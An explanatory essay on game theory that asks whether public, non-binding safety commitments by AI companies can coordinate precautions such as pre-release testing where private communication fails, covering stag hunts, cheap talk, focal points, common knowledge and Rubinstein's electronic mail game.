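# Can non-binding safety commitments coordinate behaviour where private communication fails?

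## The question and the games behind it

A non-binding safety commitment is a public statement of what a company, government or other body will do to keep a technology safe. No court or regulator enforces it. AI companies have made such commitments since 2023. One question is whether the companies mean what they say. Another is whether the commitments help them coordinate, since a company that means what it says may still hold back for fear that its rivals will not do the same.

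Suppose two firms are about to release competing AI systems. Each could delay its release by a month to let outside experts test its system. Both firms would rather have two tested systems on the market than two untested ones, since an accident with either would hurt both firms' business. But a firm that waits alone loses customers to the other, so each would wait only if it were sure the other would, and neither is sure. Their managers could discuss this privately by phone, or each firm could publicly announce that it will wait, with no penalty for changing its mind. Neither the call nor the announcements would be binding. The question is whether the announcements can get both firms to wait when private talk cannot.

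### One grid, four games

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, write such cases down in a small grid. Each firm can cooperate, which here means taking the precaution, or defect, which means skipping it. The grid gives the row player's payoff in each of the four outcomes. The letters are the usual ones, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997): R for reward, T for temptation, P for punishment and S for the "sucker" who cooperates alone.

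| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | R | S |
| **Row player defects** | T | P |

Both players face the same grid, so when one gets T the other gets S. A payoff covers everything a player cares about, not just money. If a firm's directors worry about accidents, the firm's payoffs already reflect that.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Joint cooperation is an equilibrium when R is at least as large as T, and joint defection is one when P is at least as large as S. The table gives one set of payoffs for each of four games and omits equilibria in which players choose at random.

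| Game | R | T | P | S | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination game | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Both cooperate or both defect, equally good |
| Hi-lo game | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Both cooperate (better) or both defect |
| Stag hunt | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 | Both cooperate (better) or both defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 | Both defect |

In a pure coordination game, the players' interests coincide completely and all the equilibria are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) opens its discussion of coordination with the best-known example, from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a couple lose each other in a department store and each wants only to go where the other will go. The two firms would be in the same position if they had to choose between two equally good formats for exchanging accident reports. "Cooperate" and "defect"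 would then just be names for format A and format B.

Now suppose that format A is better for both firms. Their interests still coincide, but one equilibrium is better for both than the other, which makes this a hi-lo game. The payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 come from *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018). Most people see at once that both firms should choose A, but it is much harder to derive that advice from the standard assumptions of game theory. The first case below starts from this difficulty.

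The stag hunt adds a risk to cooperating. The name comes from Rousseau's remark that hunters can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, but a man who sees a hare run past will leave his post to chase it. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, took this as the prototype of the social contract. Rousseau did not say how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, so later writers supplied the numbers. Those in the table come from the game theorist Robert Aumann. Each hunter gets 9 if they share a stag. A hunter who chases hares gets 8 if he does so alone and 7 if both do, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. The firms with the testing month are in a stag hunt. A firm that releases early while its rival waits does quite well, but not as well as if both had waited.

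In the prisoner's dilemma, the temptation T is greater than the reward R. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects in separate cells who can each confess or stay silent. The payoffs in the table come from an example in *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), in which two partners in a joint project each choose high or low effort. If the other partner works hard, slacking yields 8 and working yields 7. If the other slacks, slacking yields 6 and working yields 5. Slacking is better by one point either way, so it strictly dominates, and both partners end with 6 when they could have had 7. Each player can see that slacking is better from their own payoffs alone, without knowing anything about the other player, even whether the other is rational.

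The first three games are coordination games, meaning that they have two or more stable outcomes and each player wants to match what the other does. The prisoner's dilemma is not a coordination game, but it differs from the stag hunt only in that T is greater than R. If T rises from 8 to 10 in Aumann's numbers and nothing else changes, the hunters are in a prisoner's dilemma. For the two firms, T depends on how many customers a month's head start would bring, which each firm can only estimate for itself and can hardly estimate for its rival. Much disagreement about voluntary commitments is disagreement about the size of T. Critics such as the economists Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore hold that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for cooperation problems that people do sometimes solve, because in a true prisoner's dilemma joint cooperation is not an equilibrium and the problem has no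 solution. They think the stag hunt fits better.

### How sure a player has to be

Equilibrium selection is the problem of predicting which equilibrium players will reach when a game has several. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared equilibria in two ways. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player the highest payoff. The risk-dominant equilibrium is safer when a player is unsure what the others will do. In the stag hunt in the table, the two differ because hunting stag together gives the highest payoff, while hunting hare is safer.

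A short calculation gives the size of the risk. Let p be the probability, in one player's mind, that the other will cooperate. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and defecting has an expected payoff of pT + (1 − p)P. In a coordination game cooperating is the better choice when

p > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

With Aumann's numbers the threshold is 7/8, so a hunter who thinks his partner is 80 per cent likely to stay at his post should still go after the hare. In the hi-lo game the threshold is only 1/3, and in the pure coordination game it is 1/2. The prisoner's dilemma has no threshold, because defecting yields more at every value of p.

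Defecting is risk-dominant when the threshold is above one half, which happens when T + P is greater than R + S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma uses this test for a "stag hunt dilemma", on the assumption that a player with no information treats the other's two options as equally likely. An even more cautious player, who considers only the worst that can happen, will hunt hare in any stag hunt, because S is always the lowest payoff. The threshold and the comparison of T + P with R + S require payoffs that measure how much better one outcome is than another. The cautious player's rule and the argument in the prisoner's dilemma require only a ranking of the outcomes.

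More players make the hunt harder. The same entry has a version in which a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the others do, and a hunter who stays gets 0 if the stag escapes. With two hunters, each must think it more than 75 per cent likely that the other will stay. With five hunters, if the stag escapes when any one of them leaves, each needs the same 75 per cent chance that all four others will stay. If they decide independently, each hunter must be about 93 per cent sure of every other hunter. If each of the four were only 50 per cent likely to stay, the chance that all of them would stay is one in sixteen. Several companies are developing advanced AI systems, and they would face the same kind of problem with a precaution that works only if all of them take it.

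### Cheap talk, pledges and costly signals

If players miss the better equilibrium because they doubt one another, the natural remedy is to talk. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when it binds nobody, cannot be verified and does not directly change anyone's payoffs. It can still change payoffs indirectly, because a listener who believes it may act differently. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) applied the idea to firms considering whether to enter a market with room for only one of them.

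Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who does not. There is a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability even if hers is low, so the employer learns nothing from her claim. She may then turn to a costly signal, an act that conveys intent or character because the sender gives something up to perform it. The standard example is a long education that an applicant of low ability would not find worthwhile.

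A pledge is a public statement of what the speaker will do. Unless stated otherwise, no outsider will punish the speaker for breaking it. In the idealised games, a pledge is therefore public cheap talk. Real companies' pledges differ because outsiders can sometimes check afterwards what a company did, and a company that breaks its promise may lose some goodwill. Whether a listener should believe a pledge depends on whether the speaker would want to keep it if others believed it, and whether a speaker who did not intend to keep it would make the same pledge anyway.

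### What everyone knows that everyone knows

Cheap talk can be private or public, and the two differ in what listeners learn about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty wants two friends, Fred and Barney, to know that she will be in town tomorrow. She can e-mail each of them separately or address one message to both. Either way, both men learn that she is coming, but after separate e-mails neither knows whether the other has heard. The fact is then mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it but doesn't necessarily know that the others do.

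An announcement in a room goes further, because it makes a fact common knowledge. Suppose every student in a class has heard that the teacher will be late, but each believes that nobody else has. If one student then says it aloud to the class, nobody learns anything new about the teacher, but everyone now knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that as well, and so on without end.

The extra layers can change what people do. The usual illustration is a puzzle about a barbecue, which mathematicians have told in many versions. Two of the guests have sauce on their faces. Each guest can see every face but their own, so everybody already knows that at least one person is messy. The cook then announces that at least one guest is messy, and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves. At the second, both messy guests reach for a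 napkin. Each had seen one messy face and reasoned, "If mine were clean, the other would have seen no sauce anywhere, and would have wiped at the first ring. So mine is messy too." Neither could have reasoned this way before the cook spoke, because neither could be sure that the other knew of any sauce.

The firms depend on each other's beliefs in a similar way. Each will wait if it thinks the other is likely enough to wait, so its choice also depends on what it thinks the other expects it to do. If it is common knowledge that both will wait, each firm expects the other to wait, knows that the other expects the same of it, and so on at every level.

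Strictly defined, common knowledge requires infinitely many levels of belief about what others believe, and no human being holds that many beliefs. Some philosophers of language, including Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, require only about three levels. Experiments are needed to find out how many levels coordination takes in practice. There is also a limit to what a pledge makes common knowledge. When a firm announces that it will wait, everyone knows that everyone has heard the pledge. They may believe that the firm will keep it, but they cannot yet know that it will.

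### Three ways for private communication to fail

Private messages may fail for quite different reasons, and the cases that follow take three of them in turn.

Private communication may leave the parties unsure what the others know. Two managers on the telephone can avoid this because they hear each other, so what they say becomes common knowledge between them. But if a written message may go astray, the sender does not know whether it arrived. Uncertainty can also arise when there are more than two parties. Five firms that talk only in pairs need ten conversations, and even then each firm has only hearsay about what its rivals told one another. The electronic mail game, in which two players exchange messages over an unreliable line, isolates this uncertainty about what others know.

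Private channels may also allow side deals. Three firms might all agree to wait, but two of them might then privately agree on something that suits them better at the third's expense. The third firm cannot hear that conversation but can guess that it may happen, so it has less reason to rely on the original agreement. Better information about who received which message would not help, because two firms could still make a deal without the third. A game with three players who can send both public and private messages models this possibility.

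Finally, the law may forbid the conversation. Competitors who discuss their plans in private risk breaking antitrust law, which exists partly because such talk might raise prices. The managers of the two firms may therefore be unable to make their telephone call, even if they only want to discuss safety. AI companies faced this difficulty in 2026, when some of their leaders publicly called for slower development.

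## Whether rationality or a message settles a pure coordination game

In 1910 two railways ran from Leicester to London, the Midland to St Pancras station and the Great Central to Marylebone. The philosopher David Gauthier imagined a traveller who tells a friend that her train arrives at five past twelve. The friend agrees to meet her, but when it is too late to get in touch, both realise that each railway has a train arriving at that minute. Neither minds which station they meet at, and each knows the other doesn't either. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, gives each of them a payoff of 5 if they meet and 0 if they don't, which makes this a pure coordination game.

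Each friend should go to St Pancras if the other is more than 50 per cent likely to go there, and to Marylebone if the chance is lower. Suppose it is common knowledge that both are rational, meaning that each chooses what is best given their beliefs. The traveller learns only that her friend will go wherever he expects to find her, and he learns the same about her, so this knowledge doesn't help either of them choose a station.

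### What common knowledge of rationality leaves open

In the hi-lo game, both players get 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if they choose differently. Although both do best when both choose High, a player should choose it only if they think the other is at least 1/3 likely to do the same. A player who puts that chance at 30 per cent expects 0.6 from High and 0.7 from Low, and so should choose Low.

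A player can know that the other is rational and still put the chance so low. A rational player will choose Low if he expects the other to choose Low, and he may expect that because he thinks the other expects it of him. This chain of expectations can go on without end, and nobody in it makes a mistake, because each person responds sensibly to a belief about the next.

In 1984 the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce, working separately, turned this kind of reasoning into a general test. The test first removes every choice that would not be best under any belief about what the others will do. It then removes every choice that would be best only if someone else might make a choice already removed, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining choices are called rationalizable, and common knowledge of rationality permits all of them. The first step removes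 cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but no step removes anything in the hi-lo game, because High is the best reply to High and Low is the best reply to Low. One player may therefore choose High while the other chooses Low, so that both get nothing though neither has reasoned badly. The economist Vincent Crawford remarks in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication* (2017) that rationalizability usually rules out little or nothing in the games that interest economists.

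Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger asked in 1995 what players would have to know for their beliefs to form a Nash equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects, and none of this has to be common knowledge. If the traveller knows what her friend expects her to do, and knows that he is rational, she will expect him to choose a best reply to it. He reasons about her in the same way, so their expectations form an equilibrium.

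Common knowledge becomes relevant with three or more players, because two of them may disagree about what a third will do. Aumann and Brandenburger's result for larger groups assumes that the players' expectations are common knowledge and that their beliefs differ only because they have learned different things. This matters for pledges because firms that talk in pairs may each learn what all the others expect without those expectations becoming common knowledge.

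But these conditions don't favour one equilibrium over another. Two players who both expect Low meet them, and so do two who both expect High. Two players who each think the other has a one-in-three chance of choosing High also meet them, and this belief leaves them indifferent between the options. If they do choose High a third of the time, each can expect a payoff of only 2/3, less than they would get if both chose Low.

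### Focal points and precedent

Most people who face such a problem don't start from rationality. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if they could not communicate beforehand. The most common answer was the information booth at Grand Central Terminal, at noon. In another question, two people each write down a claim to part of $100. They get what they claimed if the claims total no more than $100, and nothing otherwise. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. Schelling called such answers focal points, choices that stand out so that each person can expect the other to expect them. He described his sample as unscientific, but Sugden notes that later experiments with money at stake confirmed his findings.

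Schelling thought that finding a focal point takes imagination more than logic. His couple in the department store may both think of the lost-and-found counter because it is funny, which is enough if each expects the other to find it funny too. In the railway case, Gauthier supposed that travellers of the time knew the Midland ran more trains and carried more passengers. That would make St Pancras the obvious place to meet, although the extra passengers do not affect either friend's payoff.

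Game theorists usually hold that rational players ignore such details and look only at the payoffs. If the friends do that, they have to treat the two stations alike. If both must get the same advice, the best advice is then to each toss a coin, and they will meet half the time. People who follow the obvious clue do better. Schelling concluded that the clue belongs in a theory of rational choice, since the theory's advice should work at least as well as what people would do without it.

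Past success is an especially common clue. The philosopher David Lewis built his book *Convention* (1969) on this idea. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls without warning after three minutes. If both people rang back, both found the line engaged, and if both waited, the call wasn't reconnected. Residents soon settled into a pattern in which the original caller rang back and the other person waited. Lewis defined a convention as a regularity of this kind. Everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do, and all this is common knowledge. No one needs to have agreed to anything. *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* points out that a new case is never quite the same as the old ones, but the more closely it resembles them, the better each party's grounds for expecting the same solution.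 Two AI firms choosing between equally good formats for accident reports would probably choose the one they already used for something similar.

### Payoff dominance and team reasoning

The hi-lo game doesn't seem to need an outside clue, because High is better for both players. In Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory, rational players choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium even when a different one is risk-dominant. In the hi-lo game, High is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

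Gauthier had already proposed much the same rule in 1975, in a paper called *Coordination*. If one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others, he argued, each player should do their part in it. He called this the Principle of Coordination, and he had an ingenious way to extend it to the two trains, where neither meeting place is better. The friends can think of their options differently. Instead of choosing between St Pancras and Marylebone, each can choose between going to the station that stands out and ignoring what stands out, which means picking a station at random. Someone who picks at random meets the other half the time, whatever the other does, so the payoffs for each friend are now these:

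| | Other seeks the obvious station | Other picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Seek the obvious station** | 5 | 2.5 |
| **Pick at random** | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The result resembles a hi-lo game, and under the Principle of Coordination both friends go to St Pancras. The economist Michael Bacharach later developed a similar idea, imagining two people who each see a picture of nine triangles and a circle and win a prize if they mark the same object. If the triangles all look alike to them, each can pick any object at random, pick any triangle at random, or choose the circle. If both do the same, their chances of a match are 1/10, 1/9 and 1 respectively.

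These arguments turn a question about what stands out into a question about why rational players should choose the best equilibrium. Sugden thinks Gauthier never answered the second question. If all players have read and trust a book of advice for every game, and it recommends High in the hi-lo game, each player expects the other to choose High and does best to choose it too. But if the book recommended Low, a player who expected the other to follow it would also do best to follow it. Showing that only the book recommending High deserves trust would require deriving its advice from the assumption that each player is individually rational, which Sugden argues can't be done.

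In his example, one footballer has the ball and can pass left or right, and his teammate can run left or right to receive it. If both go left there is a 10 per cent chance of a goal, if both go right there is an 11 per cent chance, and otherwise there is none. The day before the match, the coach tells them both to go right. One player asks why, since he should go right only if his teammate does, and the coach has given his teammate no more reason to go right than the coach has given him. The player isn't being selfish, since both men want the goal. He is asking what he should do given what he expects of his teammate, but the coach has only said what the two of them should do together.

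Bacharach and Sugden call the coach's way of thinking team reasoning. Players ask which combination of choices is best for the group, and then each does their part in it. Hayward (2023) argues similarly in *Doing Our “Best”?* that what each moral agent thinks they ought to do partly determines what the others are responding to. Agents who consider their options collectively can therefore sometimes reach better outcomes than those who only react to one another.

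Team reasoning solves the hi-lo game, but by changing what it means to be rational. Each player also still needs some confidence that the other is a team reasoner. Suppose a player expects the other to choose High if he reasons as a team member and Low if he doesn't. Choosing High is then worthwhile only if the chance that he is a team reasoner is above 1/3. For the footballers, whose two good outcomes are nearly equal, that chance must be above 10/21, or about 48 per cent.

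### Whether salience gives anyone a reason

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, argued that a focal point gives a perfectly rational player no reason to choose it. In her example, a kidnapper holds two strangers in separate cells, each with a red, a blue, a yellow and a purple button. If both press the same colour at a set time, they will go free. Otherwise they will die. While they wait, both hear a radio report on the president's birthday party, where everything is red. Red now stands out, and each knows that it stands out for the other.

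Sally can see that she should press red if Joe does. To find out whether he will, she puts herself in his place, and finds him wondering whether she will press red. Each is reasoning about the other in the same way, so neither can reach a decision by doing so. Jane Heal had argued that the salient choice is rational because it is the only way to coordinate, or at least the most reliable way. Gilbert replies that Sally and Joe would coordinate equally well if both pressed blue. Red is more reliable only if people tend to choose what stands out, and that tendency is a fact about human beings that doesn't follow from their rationality. Gilbert makes the same objection to Gauthier, since Sally should adopt his new way of thinking about her options only if Joe does too.

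Suppose the radio had instead reported that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and would do anything to avoid it. Red would stand out even more, but neither would have any reason to press it.

The argument is hard to fault given its assumptions, but Gilbert deliberately leaves out everything that Sally might know about how people behave. Even a little such knowledge makes her problem much easier. The four colours are equally good, so Sally should press red if she thinks Joe is more likely to press it than any other button, even if she gives red a 28 per cent chance and the others 24 per cent each. Schelling's results are far stronger evidence about what people will choose than she would need.

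Gilbert suspects that people feel an unreasoning pull towards the option that stands out, see that others feel it too, and have no reason to resist it. Lewis had noticed that the pull needn't be real, as long as each person believes the others will choose the option that stands out as a last resort. Gilbert found this possibility disturbing, because everyone would then be acting on reasons while wrongly believing that everyone else was acting on impulse.

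### One message, and why rational players may ignore it

Suppose the traveller now sends her friend a telegram saying "I am taking the Midland." In standard game theory, this does not necessarily settle the matter, although most people would say it does.

Suppose one player in the hi-lo game may say "High" or "Low" before both players choose. She tosses a coin to decide which word to say, then chooses Low either way. The listener chooses Low whatever he hears, and he is right to ignore the word because it has no connection with what she will do. She gains nothing by changing what she says, since he ignores it, and she would lose by choosing High when he chooses Low. Neither can do better given what the other does, so this is an equilibrium, even though each gets 1 when they could have had 2. Game theorists call it a babbling equilibrium, and Crawford notes that cheap talk always allows one.

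Common knowledge of rationality doesn't guarantee that a message will coordinate the players. Cheap talk doesn't change the payoffs, so if the listener could reasonably believe before the message that the speaker would choose Low, he can still reasonably believe it afterwards. He may even take "High" to mean that she will choose Low. The two friends could use a private code in which each station's name meant the other station, as long as both used it. To coordinate on a station by talking, they must therefore coordinate on what the words mean. Joseph Farrell showed in 1988 that even with unlimited conversation the players need not end up in an equilibrium, unless one assumes from the start that the conversation and the game together are in one.

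### Hodgson's argument about promises

David Hodgson had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). An act-utilitarian always does whatever will have the best consequences overall in the case at hand. Hodgson imagined a society whose members are all perfectly rational act-utilitarians and know this about each other. He argued that they could not even make useful promises, although they all want the same thing.

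Suppose the traveller promises to take the Midland. She will keep her promise only if that does the most good, which it usually does because the other person is counting on it. Her friend knows this, so he will count on it only if he has reason to think she will take the Midland. Her promise would give him that reason if it made her more likely to go, but it does so only if he is already counting on it. According to Hodgson, the promise therefore changes nothing. He thought the same of ordinary statements, since a listener gains nothing from them without some reason to expect the truth.

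If Hodgson was right, promises in this society would raise no expectations. That would be awkward for utilitarians, because simple act-consequentialist theories explain the duty to keep promises by the expectations that promises raise (Liberman 2020). MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* points out that this would not obviously make act-utilitarianism false. The theory might be true even if people would do better not to believe it, or at least not to live by it all the time.

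Lewis replied to Hodgson in 1972 with an example much like Gilbert's later one. Two rational utilitarians sit in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green button, and they do good only if they press the same colour. One sends the other the message "I pushed red". Hodgson's reasoning implies that this gives the recipient no reason to press red. Lewis answered that Hodgson had wrongly assumed that his utilitarians know only what he had put into the description of them. They could also know that they speak a common language and that its speakers tell the truth when it is useful for others to believe them, and knowing this is consistent with being a perfect utilitarian. If the recipient trusts the message, telling the truth has the best consequences, so the sender tells the truth and the trust is justified.

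Gauthier replied that Hodgson had found a gap in act-utilitarianism, not a contradiction. He proposed adding a further principle, the Principle of Coordination, to settle choices the theory leaves open. A promise could then help by making one of several equally good outcomes stand out. Sugden objects that the principle is not really an addition to act-utilitarianism, because an act-utilitarian asks what her own act will bring about, while the principle is advice to all the players together. That is closer to rule-utilitarianism, in which people follow the rules that would be best if everyone followed them.

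Lewis's reply has a weakness too. *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* argues that a precedent of truthfulness could never have become established in a society whose only public principle was to do what is best. If so, anyone who points to the habit of telling the truth is assuming what Hodgson denies.

Hodgson's argument seems right as a claim about what can be proved. Nobody can derive from shared goals and common knowledge of rationality that a promise will make any difference, because the babbling equilibrium satisfies all of his assumptions and talk in it is idle. But it doesn't follow that promises would be idle, which is what he wanted to show, because another equilibrium satisfies the same assumptions, and in it people keep their promises and others rely on them. The circularity he described can also support keeping a promise. If the friend does count on the traveller to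 take the Midland, she has every reason to take it, and he was right to count on her.

People's expectations of each other determine which of the two equilibria they are in, and real people have a long history of making and keeping promises. Hodgson's utilitarians would have no such history on their first day. Some of them would still meet by luck, but they couldn't use pure reason to answer the question Gilbert raised about salience, which is whether that success would give them a reason to do the same again.

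Lewis's solution also depends on what the speaker wants. *Game theory, cheap talk and post‐truth politics* (2018) observes that for Lewis, and for game theorists who followed him, truthful signalling comes from aligned interests. The example assumes that the two friends' interests align, which isn't true of parties who could gain by deceiving each other.

### Taking words at their usual meaning

Farrell addressed this by assuming that the two players share a language and that a listener believes the literal meaning of any credible message. To be credible, a message about the speaker's plans should at least be self-committing, which means the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. "I am taking the Midland" is self-committing, because if the friend believes it and goes to St Pancras, the traveller wants to be there. It is also self-signalling, which means she wants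 him to believe it only if it is true. If she were going to Marylebone, a friend who believed her would be at the wrong station.

In the hi-lo game, "High" and "Low" are both self-committing, but a speaker who expects the listener to believe her will say "High" because it gives her a payoff of 2 rather than 1. With one speaker and Farrell's assumption, both players therefore reach the better outcome.

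Two speakers can be worse than one. Suppose two firms announce their choice of accident-report format at the same moment, and each picks one of two equally good formats at random. Half the time their announcements will match, and each can believe the other. If they don't match, neither firm knows which to follow. If the firms then have to guess, they will choose the same format three times out of four overall. Each further round of announcements halves the chance of failure, so with three rounds they succeed 15 times out of 16. Letting one firm speak first would work better still.

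*Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection* (2020) models a longer conversation. Before a game, the players make as many public announcements as they like about their plans. They share a vague initial forecast of how people usually play. An announcement is credible only if it would be a sensible response either to that forecast, updated by what the players have said, or to the other player's credible announcements so far. In the hi-lo game, once more than a third of one player's credible announcements have been "High", the other has good reason to say "High" too. If the conversation settles, it settles on a Nash equilibrium, and players who choose their announcements well reach an efficient one, meaning no other equilibrium would be better for everybody.

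In a babbling equilibrium, each player already knows that the other will ignore what they say. The paper rules this out in its model by assuming that players take words at face value and don't know in advance how the others will talk. It notes that even a tiny cost for sending a message would also rule out babbling, but then the messages would no longer strictly be cheap talk.

Two friends can coordinate through a private telegram as well as through a notice in the newspaper, provided the telegram arrives and both know that it has. If five firms had to settle on one format, a public announcement would also mean that no firm had to wonder whether the others had heard.

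### Players who reason only a few steps

Level-k models are based on how people reason in experiments. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 player assumes the other player is at level 0 and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player assumes the other is at level 1, and so on. According to Crawford, estimates from experiments usually put most people at levels 1 to 3 and few or none at level 0.

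In the models, level-0 players usually choose at random when there is no communication. A level-1 player in the hi-lo game then expects a payoff of 1 from High and 1/2 from Low, so she chooses High, and players at every higher level do the same. One step of reasoning is therefore enough to lead players to High, whereas common knowledge of perfect rationality does not rule out Low. The same reasoning does not help in the example with the two trains, because both stations are equally good against a friend who picks at random.

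If the traveller can send a message, she and her friend meet whatever levels they reason at, as long as neither is at level 0. Tore Ellingsen and Robert Östling (2010) and Crawford assume that a level-0 speaker tells the truth, so a level-1 listener believes the message and goes to the station it names. A level-1 traveller expects her friend to ignore her, so she has no reason to prefer either train. In Ellingsen and Östling's version, players slightly prefer honesty when nothing else is at stake, so she names the station she is going to. At level 2, the traveller expects her friend to believe her, and the friend expects her to be honest. Ellingsen and Östling found more generally that in symmetric games with two players and two choices, a message from one side never makes an equilibrium outcome less likely, although it sometimes lowers the players' average payoff.

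These models also assume that words have their usual meaning, but they require less of the players than Farrell's account does. Hardly anyone has to be a level-0 truth-teller. The others only have to reason as if somebody might be, which is close to the possibility that Lewis described and Gilbert found disturbing. The models' main support comes from experiments, so they are better evidence about what people will do with a message than about what perfectly rational players should do. They also cover only messages from a short, fixed list. Crawford noted in 2017 that no model could yet explain what people gain from an ordinary conversation, in which the traveller could ask her friend whether he had understood.

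## The electronic mail game and experiments on public advice

Suppose the traveller's friend wires back to confirm that her telegram arrived. If telegrams sometimes get lost, he can't be sure that his reply reached her, and he may wonder whether she will go to St Pancras without it. She can confirm his confirmation, but then she can't be sure that telegram arrived. Two people who hear an announcement in the same room have no such doubts. This contrast is the main theoretical reason to expect public statements to succeed where private messages fail, but it is much less sharp in laboratory experiments.

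### Two generals and a messenger

The computer scientist Jim Gray described the problem in 1978 as a military one. As Lederman (2017) tells it in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, two divisions of an army hold hills on either side of a valley, with the enemy between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will suffer a catastrophic defeat, so neither general will attack unless he believes the other will. Because of thick fog, the generals can communicate only through a messenger, who has to cross the enemy camp.

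Suppose the northern general sends word to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. The southern general now knows the plan, but the northern general doesn't know that, so the messenger goes back with a reply. If the reply arrives, the northern general knows that the southern general has the plan, but the southern general doesn't know that the reply arrived. Each successful trip adds one level of knowledge about what the other general knows, but common knowledge requires infinitely many levels.

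If the generals insist on never attacking alone, no plan that relies on the messenger can work. Suppose a plan did work. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, so he attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if it doesn't arrive, or the sender would sometimes attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, so the generals would have to attack without having communicated at all.

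The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses generalised this result in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, motivated by networks of computers, which often have to reach agreement over lines that may fail. They proved that parties cannot attain common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed, and that without common knowledge they cannot act simultaneously, in the strict sense of being certain to act together.

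Few firms would insist on certainty before delaying a product. The generals' argument doesn't apply to a firm that would accept, say, a 1 per cent risk of waiting alone. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that a similar problem can arise even for players who will accept a risk if the odds are good enough.

### The electronic mail game

*Rubinstein's Proof*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the two players Lizzi and Joanna. Each chooses between a safe action and a risky one. In Lederman's version of the payoffs, the safe action always yields 0. The risky action yields 1 if conditions are good and both players take it, and −2 otherwise. A fair coin toss determines whether conditions are good or bad, and only Lizzi learns the result.

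If conditions are good, Lizzi's computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's. Each computer then replies to every message it receives. Each message has the same small probability e of being lost, and the exchange ends when a message is lost. Each player then sees how many messages her own computer has sent and chooses her action.

When conditions are good, the players are in a stag hunt. By the threshold formula, the risky action is worthwhile only if the probability that the other player also takes it is more than 2/3. If good conditions were common knowledge, both players could take the risk and get 1 each. The table shows how the exchange can end if one message in ten is lost.

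| Conditions | Messages Lizzi sent | Messages Joanna sent | What ended the exchange | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 | It never began | 0.5 |
| Good | 1 | 0 | Lizzi's first message failed | 0.05 |
| Good | 1 | 1 | Joanna's first reply failed | 0.045 |
| Good | 2 | 1 | Lizzi's second message failed | 0.0405 |
| Good | 2 | 2 | Joanna's second reply failed | 0.0365 |

The table continues this way indefinitely. Rubinstein proved that if it is common knowledge that both players are rational, neither ever takes the risky action, however many messages arrive. The proof works along the chain one step at a time.

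If Lizzi has sent no message, she knows that conditions are bad, so she takes the safe action.

If Joanna has sent no message, either conditions are bad or Lizzi's first message failed. The odds are 0.5 to 0.05, so she puts a probability of 10/11 on bad conditions. Even if she were sure that Lizzi would take the risk in good conditions, the risky action would lose her 19/11 on average, so she takes the safe action.

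If Lizzi has sent one message and received no reply, she knows that conditions are good. Either her message failed or Joanna's reply did, with odds of 0.05 to 0.045, so Lizzi puts the probability that Joanna heard nothing at 10/19. If Joanna heard nothing, she will play safe. Even if Joanna were certain to take the risk after receiving the message, Lizzi would expect to lose 11/19 by taking it, so she plays safe too.

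Joanna is in the same position if she has sent one reply. Lizzi probably never received it, in which case she has sent only one message and plays safe.

The odds are the same at every later step. A player's last message fails with probability e, and it arrives but the answer fails with probability (1 − e)e. Given that no answer came, the probability that her own message failed is

e / [e + (1 − e)e] = 1/(2 − e),

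which is above one half whenever messages can fail at all. If it did fail, the other player is one step earlier in the chain, and the proof has already shown that she will play safe there. The chance that she will take the risk is therefore below one half, when it would have to be above 2/3.

A more reliable line doesn't help. If only one message in a hundred is lost, an exchange that starts in good conditions averages 100 messages. Both players then know that conditions are good, know that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels. But each still thinks it slightly more likely than not that her last message was lost, and still plays safe. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would behave this way.

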